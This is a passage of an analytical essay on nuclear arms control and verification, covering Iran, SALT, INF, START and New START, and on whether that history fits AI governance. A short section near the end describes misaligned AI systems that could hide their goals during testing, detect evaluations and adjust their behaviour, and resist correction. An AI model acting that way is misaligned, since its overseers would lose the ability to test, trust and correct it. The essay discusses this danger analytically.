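| American withdrawal, 2018 | Stock later grew to nearly 50 times the limit | Unclear; officials spoke more openly of a bomb | Worsened from 2021 |
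| Attacks, 2025–26 | Wrecked the known enrichment plants; uranium remains | Unknown | Lost almost everywhere but Bushehr |

There is good evidence from Iran that force gained time where agreements had failed. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges that the June 2025 attacks knocked out, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). In March 2026 the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 deal, concludes that the strikes set Iran back more than diplomacy ever did.

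That conclusion depends on the starting point. The attacks almost certainly gained time compared with June 2025, when Iran was about a week from having enough material for a bomb, but not compared with 2017, when inspectors could confirm that Iran held no 60% uranium. FDD's argument about the future is stronger, because the deal's limits on Iran's enrichment capacity would have begun to expire in January 2026. But that was a reason to negotiate an extension while the limits still held, and the United States left the deal more than seven years before they would have begun to expire.

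It is also hard to establish how much time the attacks gained. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that nobody could independently check the American and Israeli claim of up to two years, because inspectors could not visit the plants. The attackers struck again after eight months. If they have to keep doing so, each attack gains only a temporary delay and gives Iran another reason to hide what it rebuilds. Although the Institute for Science and International Security thinks the strikes were very effective, its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a possible site for new centrifuges.

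The opposing argument is that force destroyed the knowledge that control depends on. Other countries can respond to a breakout attempt only once they detect it, so their warning time is the breakout time minus the time detection takes. Under the 2015 deal, breakout would have taken a year and detection a month, leaving eleven months' warning. If Iran would now need six months and foreign intelligence noticed after two, there would be four months' warning, much more than in June 2025. If intelligence took seven months to notice, there would be no warning.

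The case for force therefore depends on whether spies and satellites can do the inspectors' work. They may be able to in Iran, where Israel knew enough in 2025 to kill senior officers and scientists in their homes. But intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2003 they wrongly concluded that Iraq had one, although inspectors on the ground had correctly reported no evidence of it.

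Bombing inspected plants can also make other governments less willing to declare theirs. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, studied attacks on nuclear programmes, many of whose targets were under IAEA safeguards. A government that declares a plant gives its location to an agency whose members include its enemies. The inspectors did not order the attacks on Osirak or Natanz, but officials deciding whether to declare another plant may still worry that doing so would expose it to attack.

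It is less clear whether force makes a government want the bomb more. Braut-Hegghammer suggested in 2011 that this depends on how advanced the programme is. A country with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive, and Syria did not rebuild after Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007. A country that can already make fissile material, such as Iran in her example, has the expertise and the officials to start again, and an attack may convince them that they need a deterrent. So far there is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a weapon, which is weak evidence against her prediction. But Iraq's secret programme also took years to come to light, and there are now almost no inspectors in Iran to find one.

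Force and inspections worked best together in Iraq after 1991, when the defeated government had to accept inspectors as a condition of peace. The threat of invasion got inspectors back into Iraq in 2002. Coercion also helped produce the Iran deal, which offered sanctions relief in return for access. The bombings of Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 came with no arrangement for inspections afterwards, and inspectors lost the access they had in both countries. The June 2026 memorandum could still provide for inspections in Iran, because someone will have to measure the uranium before and after Iran dilutes it.

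Even if Iran cooperates fully, inspectors may never be able to account for all of its enriched uranium. The agency has good records from before the attacks, including a count of tagged cylinders, but Rauf warns that the bombing may have scattered some of the uranium among rubble and unexploded bombs. If inspectors recovered 400 of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, the missing 41 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. Inspectors might be unable to tell whether it was in the debris or in a hidden plant.

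## When do rivals limit their own arsenals, and how do they check?

No outside power could force the United States or the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, as the winners of the Gulf War forced Iraq to. The two superpowers limited their own arsenals only when both wanted limits and each could check the other. Such agreements have never been common. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Even that count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and treaties open to almost every country, such as the NPT.

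### Enough to catch a cheat, too little to help an attacker

Arms races are puzzling because rivals that match each other's weapons end up roughly where they started, only poorer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat on any limit, is not enough, because a government can prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they like. In their model, if inspections had no other effect, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors would notice a violation at once, and the rival could respond as quickly as it would to an open build-up. Until then, both sides would save the cost of the race.

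Inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the treaty. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. For a deal to work, inspections must reveal enough that a government expects to be caught if it cheats, but not so much that its rival would rather use what it has learned to attack or to win an arms race than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

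Suppose restraint would save a state 10 units, and a rival who exploited what its inspectors saw would cost it 30. If *r* is the chance of that happening, the deal is worth accepting only if

10 > 30*r*, which means *r* < 1/3.

Suppose also that the rival insists on at least a 70% chance of catching a violation. The table applies both conditions to invented cases.

| Weapon and method of checking | Chance of catching a violation | Chance that the rival exploits what it sees | Result |
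|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos, watched by satellite | 90% | 0% | Deal without inspectors |
| Missiles on trucks, watched by satellite | 40% | 0% | No deal, because the rival would miss too much |
| Missiles on trucks, with inspectors at one factory gate | 75% | 15% | Deal with inspectors |
| Missiles on trucks, with inspectors anywhere at any time | 95% | 50% | No deal, because the inspected state would be in too much danger |

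In the last row, the inspected state would lose 5 units on average (10 − 0.5 × 30), so it refuses even if it doesn't plan to cheat. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a government is hiding banned weapons.

The theory also predicts which limits are easier to agree on. Two rivals should find it easier to keep a hundred nuclear weapons each than to give them all up, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when the other side has none. A ban on making fissile material should be easier to agree on than a ban on turning it into bombs, because that could be done at any of many military bases. Secretive governments should be harder to bring into a deal than open ones, because inspections would reveal more new information about them.

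### Battleships and bombers

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries.

Between the wars, the great powers limited their large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies and reporters could watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Armies and air forces were much harder to count, because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have helped, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them despite France's insistence. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspections might show that some of Britain's military stocks had fallen to "a dangerously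 low level". Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Saddam Hussein had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after his weapons were gone. The office that had hidden them also handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

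This evidence is good because it comes largely from private discussions, where governments had less reason to invent excuses. But Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study, and once talks have failed, it is easier to conclude that inspections were too dangerous. The Cold War allows a better test, because the same two governments failed to reach some agreements but later reached similar ones.

### What satellites could count

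As early as 1951, the CIA advised that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided this tradeoff by prohibiting nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell explosions from earthquakes.

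In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's government proposed freezing the numbers of long-range missiles and bombers, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials privately disliked the idea of inspections too, partly because inspectors might learn how American warheads were designed to get past defences.

On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side only two missile defence sites. The other agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. *SALT I* (1972) provided that each side would check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Neither side could interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately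 conceal anything from it. Satellites can detect a silo or a submarine under construction but can't count the missiles in a warehouse, so SALT I limited launchers, whereas the 1964 proposal had dealt with the missiles themselves.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with the change between 1964 and 1972, but the military balance and American politics had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, whereas by 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the Vietnam War had turned much of Congress against new weapons. In 1969 the Senate approved money for missile defence by a single vote. Nixon had private doubts about SALT I, but it was the best available way to cap a Soviet build-up that he could not count on Congress to match. Soviet parity and American politics therefore help to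 explain why both governments wanted the agreement that satellites had made possible.

SALT I did not limit warheads. The United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union partly because it was fitting several separately aimed warheads to each missile, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986. In 1985, the strategist Thomas Schelling, who had helped develop the theory of arms control, complained that negotiators were arguing about numbers while better accuracy made a first strike more feasible. Cameron thinks a stable balance was never the only aim. Both superpowers also wanted to preserve their joint dominance, and American leaders wanted a technological edge to convince allies that the United States would defend them.

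### A scanner at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many were carried on trucks that could move at night, so satellites alone could not check compliance.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. As a deal came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. Critics inside the government called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have demanded to see a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspections altogether.

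The most difficult site was a Soviet factory at Votkinsk. It had made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and it still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty would allow. The first stages of the two missiles looked the same, but the second stages had different dimensions. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate to measure the second stage inside a closed canister. The scanner let inspectors confirm that a departing missile was not an SS-20 without learning how the SS-25 worked.

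Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how dangerous inspections were. In August 1986 the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, warned the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The politicians outvoted him. They had concluded that the generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment, and inspections would also help Mikhail Gorbachev supervise them.

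By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. Inspectors watched them being burned, blown up or crushed, and could visit former missile sites at short notice. Each country also kept inspectors at the gate of one factory in the other.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory, since negotiators made inspections much less dangerous and then reached an agreement. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader who wanted an agreement, which may partly explain why they reached one.

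### When political change helps

In her book, Vaynman tries to explain the timing of arms control deals. She argues that political upheaval in a rival state, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes a deal more likely because other governments become less sure of their beliefs about that state. It can be enough that they are no longer certain it will cheat, even if they don't believe its new leader is friendly.

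Suppose a state gains 10 units if both sides keep a deal and loses 30 if its rival cheats without being caught. Inspectors would catch cheating 90% of the time, soon enough to prevent the loss, but the state would lose 3 units in money and exposed secrets.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value without inspectors | Value with inspectors | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 5.7 | Restraint without inspectors |
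| 50% | −10.0 | 0.5 | Treaty with inspectors |
| 90% | −26.0 | −4.7 | No agreement |

A state that is almost sure its rival would cheat won't sign anything. If political change makes it less sure, a treaty becomes worth the risk, but only with strict inspections. Vaynman calls this path "risking". Friendlier states can instead come to trust each other less. If the chance of cheating rises from 10% to 20%, checking becomes worthwhile (4.4 units against 2.0). Vaynman expects such states to "hedge" by writing down their informal understanding and adding light checks, such as an exchange of reports.

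She uses the INF Treaty as her main example of risking. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new leaders in Moscow really meant to limit their weapons. Gorbachev's advisers had also been trying to interpret Reagan's troubles at home after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

It is hard to tell from this case whether uncertainty about Gorbachev mattered more than what he wanted. Vaynman's dissertation, also titled *Enemies in Agreement* (2014), covers a larger sample of agreements, from 1816 to 2007, and finds that changes of leadership and unrest both made agreements more likely, after allowing for other influences. But that is an average, and political change often produces no agreement. New presidents took office in Washington in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and the only nuclear arms agreement with Russia that followed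 was a five-year extension of New START.

### Counting warheads under covers

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two sides signed in July 1991, extended the INF methods to long-range weapons.

| Agreement | In force | Main limits for each side | How the two sides checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I launcher freeze | 1972–77 | About 1,050 American and 1,620 Soviet launchers on land; up to 710 and 950 on submarines | Satellites and other national means |
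| INF | 1988–2019 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites and data; inspections until 2001 |
| START | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads, counted by formula, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data, notifications, inspections and data from missile tests |
| New START | 2011–26 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data, notifications and up to 18 inspections a year |

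START counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, however many a missile actually carried. New START counted the actual number on each missile, so inspectors had to look more closely.

Every six months the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, each with its own identifying number. They notified each other when they moved a missile to a new base or destroyed one. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base with deployed weapons, and they named the base only after arriving in the country. The hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts then exposed the missile's front section, with covers hiding the design of the warheads. The inspectors counted the covered objects and could use a radiation detector to test any object that the hosts said was not a warhead.

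A small number of inspections can still deter large violations. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts two extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors check ten missiles at random each year, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year (1 − 0.9^10) and a 96% chance within three years. The cheating would add 80 warheads, about 5% of the permitted total, which is a small enough advantage that inspectors can tolerate some delay in finding it. This is why a limit in the hundreds or thousands is easier to check than a ban.

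By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. But inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and stopped the exchange of data, but promised to keep to the limits. For its last three years, New START therefore depended on satellites and other intelligence, as SALT I had. With these, the two sides could count silos and submarines but not the warheads on a missile.

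### Did the treaties shrink the arsenals?

The world has fewer nuclear warheads than in 1986, but the treaties may not be the main reason. Most of the decline in the American stockpile did not follow the treaties' timetable, according to figures published by the U.S. Department of Energy.

| End of September | Warheads in the American stockpile | Nearby events |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 23,575 | Signing of the INF Treaty, that December |
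| 1990 | 21,392 | End of the Cold War |
| 1994 | 10,979 | START takes effect, that December |
| 2001 | 10,526 | Both sides reach START's limits, that December |
| 2007 | 5,709 | Cuts ordered by President George W. Bush |
| 2010 | 5,066 | Signing of New START, that April |
| 2018 | 3,785 | Both sides had reached New START's limits in February |
| 2023 | 3,748 | Russia had suspended its participation in February |

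The United States cut its nuclear stockpile by nearly half in the four years before START took effect. Many of the weapons it removed were short-range ones that no treaty covered. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw almost all of these from service, and Gorbachev made a similar promise eight days later. Neither leader asked for inspections. In START's first seven years, by contrast, the American stockpile fell by only 4%, because the treaty limited deployed long-range weapons and the United States could put the surplus into storage. The second large cut, under George W. Bush, also went well beyond what any treaty required.

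The end of the Cold War therefore explains most of the decline in total numbers. A warhead in West Germany had little purpose once the Soviet army was withdrawing. But the treaties contributed in ways the totals don't show. The elder Bush made his announcement two months after signing START, when each side already had a detailed account of the other's long-range forces. START also gave Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan a legal framework for giving up the Soviet weapons they had inherited. The case that a treaty itself caused reductions is strongest for the INF Treaty, because the two sides signed it almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell, and the Soviet Union destroyed hundreds of modern missiles to comply with it.

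A treaty can also delay cuts if each side waits for the other. In 2013 President Barack Obama said the United States could safely reduce its deployed long-range warheads by up to another third. He wanted Russia to reduce its own too, but Russia was not interested, and he did not make the cut alone.

### The case against arms control

The numbers above partly support critics who conclude that treaties merely ratify what governments have already decided to do. But a treaty still matters when a government will give up a weapon only if its rival does the same, even if both sides want that result. The United States would hardly have scrapped its new missiles in Europe in 1987 while the Soviet Union kept the SS-20.

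The strategist Colin Gray made a related complaint, that arms control works best when it is needed least, because enemies who need limits can't agree on them as easily as friends who don't. Trachtenberg (2025), a former deputy under secretary of defence for policy, applies this to Russia and China in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that the United States wants stability because it likes the existing order, whereas its two rivals want to overturn that order and are building weapons to do so. If he is right, designing better inspections will not help.

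Egel and Vaynman (2021) reply in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that states have reached agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good, and that negotiators need a shared interest rather than trust. They cite the INF Treaty, though relations had improved a good deal by the time Reagan and Gorbachev signed it. A rival that wants to change the world order may still want to avoid an accidental war or save money. The evidence since 2014 favours Gray more, because the INF Treaty and New START both broke down as US-Russian relations worsened.

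Trachtenberg also objects that Moscow cheats. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It also encrypted missile test data that it had promised to leave readable under SALT II, a 1979 agreement that never formally took effect. Russia later deployed a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew.

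Egel and Vaynman accept that the Soviet Union cheated, but point out that its violations did not stop it and the United States from negotiating the INF Treaty and START. Arms control agreements since 1972 have set up joint commissions where each side can raise complaints without abandoning the agreement. Most of the worst violations happened where inspectors could not look. INF inspections ended in 2001, years before Russia is thought to have tested the banned missile. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme in violation of a 1972 treaty that had no inspections at all. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States still opposed routine inspections when that programme came to light, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

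The critics have a stronger case about what treaties leave out. Trachtenberg notes that American officials had hoped limits on missile defence would make a Soviet buildup unnecessary, but the Soviet Union built up its most threatening missiles after 1972. The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 also had a downside. The next day Russia pulled out of START II, a successor to START that had never taken effect, although New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* describes it as already moribund.

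### No limits after February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had used the only extension the treaty allowed in 2021, so keeping its limits would have required a new arrangement. According to the Quincy Institute, President Trump told *The New York Times* in January, "If it expires, it expires." He turned down Putin's offer to observe the old limits for another year.

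The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that includes China, but that no negotiations have begun with Russia or China. Ifft's *Nuclear Arms Control in the First Year of the Second Trump Administration* gives a less strategic reason for the lack of a successor to New START, saying that staff turnover and slow appointments left few people to prepare one.

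China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons. It has traditionally said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first, since each still has several times as many weapons as China. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests a further reason, which is that a small force depends on the enemy not knowing where all of it is. Inspections that helped an attacker find 100 warheads would have exposed less than 3% of the usable US stockpile, but 16% of China's.

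A three-way limit is also hard to design. If all three countries could deploy 1,550 warheads each, the United States would face 3,100 in two potentially hostile countries. If it could deploy 3,100, Russia and China would each face a rival with twice as many as their own. The Arms Control Association proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze their forces at present levels. A freeze would be simpler, but it would hold China's stockpile at about a sixth of the American one. Egel and Vaynman suggest that the United States should consider unequal terms and offer limits on missile defence, which it has avoided since 2002. Trump's Golden Dome plan makes such an offer less likely.

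Political disputes outside the nuclear field have interrupted arms control talks. China and the United States last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026, officials from both countries met quietly to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for about 80 minutes. In their joint declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration sets no limits on their arsenals. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)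 reports that the leaders gave no timetable for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen, but the declaration does not mention it.

Much of this was old. The three countries, Britain and France had endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in a January 2022 statement, which also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since about 2010 without any tangible result on disarmament. A meeting of the three leaders was new, however. Xi's statement also did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

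The omission may mean China has become more flexible, but Trump's account suggests the demand remains. He told Fox News that morning that the Chinese were willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and called this "a hard thing to do". Such a cut would leave about 1,700 warheads in the usable American stockpile, still nearly three times as many as China has.

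## How far does advanced AI resemble nuclear weapons for this purpose?

Nuclear history is a guide to governing AI only as far as AI shares the features that helped limit nuclear weapons, even if the two are equally dangerous. A bomb needs rare material that only large plants can make, which gave inspectors and suppliers something to control. Extra warheads eventually added little security, so the two superpowers could agree on limits.

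An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Its developer sets the weights by training the model on huge amounts of data, which can take many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. Answering one user's question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

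| Feature that affected nuclear control | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, but anyone with a finished model can copy it |
| Visible facilities | Large plants, though some stayed hidden | Large data centres, whose purpose is hard to see from outside |
| Few civilian uses of the dangerous form | Few for uranium enriched to 90% | The same model can do civilian and military work |
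| State ownership | Governments ran almost all weapons work | Companies build almost all leading models |
| Slow change | Same basic materials since 1945 | New leading models every few months |
| Agreed view of the harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No comparable event |
| Stable balance | Secure retaliation made extra weapons less useful | Unknown |

### Chips and copies

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe how few companies supply them. NVIDIA dominates chip design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this concentration could make AI's physical inputs easier to control than those of nuclear weapons. The United States already restricts chip exports to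 China.

Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, argue that suppliers can't deny chips to others as they can deny plutonium, because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China and Chinese firms may learn to make their own. But nuclear suppliers couldn't stop the Soviet Union or Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons either. Denial mostly delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, and it could also delay the spread of advanced AI.

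A bigger difference is that a finished model is a file, so someone can copy its weights and leave the original in place. Giving away a bomb or stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock. After a model is copied, an inspector who compared the records with the stock, as the IAEA does for uranium, would find nothing missing. Many developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these "open-weight" models afterwards. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data.

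Chips also become a weaker barrier as developers learn to do more with them. A simple plutonium bomb still takes several kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research on image recognition in which better methods halved the compute needed for a given result in less than a year. Suppose a model now takes 100,000 chips to train, and the requirement halves every nine months. In three years, an equally capable model would take

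100,000 × (1/2)^(36/9) = 6,250 chips,

and in six years about 390.

The leading models have kept using more compute anyway, because developers use the savings to make them more capable. The value of controlling chips therefore depends on the kind of danger. If the main danger is a rival getting ahead, a shortage of chips will keep slowing that rival down. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone design a virus, more people will be able to afford such a model every year.

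### How far behind are the followers?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how far the best open-weight models trailed publicly available models with secret weights on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, he found when a model with secret weights had first scored as well on a broad index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 have been roughly two to six months behind when they came out, so the leaders have not pulled away.

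Other measures of the gap vary. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports a different index on which Kimi scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably a better guide, since developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

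Even a ten-month lead is short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and China took 19 years. A few months' lead could still be valuable if AI improves quickly enough, but it leaves very little time to negotiate a treaty.

The models that spread can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how one of them, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* proposes using the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer" for preparing defences. Three months may be enough to repair a browser, but it is hardly enough to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

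### Data centres, customers and companies

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what it computes. Chips also leave no trace of past work comparable to the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors collect. A developer can use fewer chips for longer, since 10,000 chips running for 300 days can in principle do as much work as 100,000 running for 30. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that this tradeoff complicates efforts to catch cheating early.

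Nuclear inspectors can check how enriched uranium is, but no similar number separates peaceful AI from dangerous AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

Countries denied AI would also lose more than countries denied nuclear technology do. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. Any bargain like the NPT's would therefore have to offer these countries much more.

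Governments ran almost all nuclear weapons work, but by Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. This may make AI easier to control. Courts can fine a company billions of dollars, as Emery-Xu and colleagues observe, whereas nobody can reliably make a great power keep a treaty. The advantage will last only while governments leave AI to companies, and Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that they will once its military value becomes clear. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast about nuclear risk, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

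### Will the race level off?

The NPT has needed no amendment to keep up with technology, because a bomb still takes uranium or plutonium, and its members review it only every five years. An AI treaty that named particular abilities or amounts of compute would need revising far more often. In the six months to early December 2026 alone, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable set new highs on Raschka's index.

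Governments also disagree about how much harm AI could do. Hiroshima and Nagasaki left no doubt about what the bomb did, but AI has not caused deaths on that scale. Even so, agreement about the harm would not guarantee agreement on controls. The 1946 talks on international control began less than a year after the bombings and still failed.

Whether AI will reach a stable balance is hardest to predict. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is unknown whether AI has an equivalent of nuclear powers' secure second strike, a point beyond which further advances add little. If developers learn to build capable systems that reliably follow instructions, they may see little reason to risk building anything more powerful. But if every improvement brings a further military advantage, governments will always be tempted to take the next risk. Klyman and Piliero expect the advantages to keep growing.

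### A system that its builder may not control

A nuclear weapon has no goals of its own, although a false alarm could start a nuclear war by mistake. An AI system might have goals its developer did not intend, because training rewards behaviour that looks good to the developer. Researchers call such a system misaligned. If it were capable enough, it might hide its goals during testing and resist correction.

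The nearest nuclear precedent is the worry among Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They correctly calculated that it would not. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI system, so developers depend on tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) explains that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model lacks one. Leading models can also detect tests, with up to 80% accuracy in one study the paper cites, and adjust their behaviour. Inspectors who measure uranium don't have to worry that it will behave differently during an inspection, and they don't need to be cleverer than the people who enriched it.

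This danger weakens the case for dominance, because a country could win the race to build advanced AI and then lose control of it. It also makes every additional developer a source of risk. If each of *n* developers has an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95^*n*,

which is 23% for five developers and 40% for ten. Leaving only one would cut the risk to 5%, provided it stayed equally careful. A single developer that rushed and accepted a 30% risk would be more dangerous than five careful ones. And if all the developers use the same methods, their systems may fail for the same reasons, so reducing their number would help less.

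Rivals could share an interest in avoiding a loss of control over advanced AI, as the superpowers did in avoiding accidental war. But they would have to believe the danger was real before it caused a disaster.

### Does the comparison mislead?

Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear comparison raises false hopes of stopping the spread of models and diverts effort from more practical work. They would rather build on existing regulators and on bodies that manage widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They also argue that a country's first bomb transforms its position at once, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Rebecca Gibbons, who wrote a book on why countries joined the NPT, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

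The critics are right about most uses of AI. A program that decides who gets a bank loan needs a financial regulator, and an agency modelled on the IAEA would add nothing. Their argument is weaker for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Readers who think it is likely soon will find the proposed alternative of aviation-style standards inadequate, because such standards are not designed to stop one country from overpowering the rest.

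*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Many of the ways they use that history don't require the two technologies to be very similar, which is a point in the comparison's favour. Some authors adapt concepts. One group combined theories of arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Others look for warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos, and concluded that an AI project shouldn't postpone its safety work in the hope that secrecy will protect its lead. Hatz adds that the 1946 plan makes equally radical proposals for AI easier to discuss.

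This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it can't show that policies copied from that history would work. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case, so most of the authors in the sample had already found the comparison useful. The comparison is most reliable as a source of warnings, because a difference between the technologies can be the lesson. For example, knowing why the IAEA can account for uranium helps explain why it couldn't account for copied AI models. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, takes a more practical lesson from the history of nuclear verification, which is to do the technical work before a political opportunity appears.

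### Four ways to govern military AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that only four arrangements might control advanced AI in the hands of states.

| Arrangement | How it would work | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
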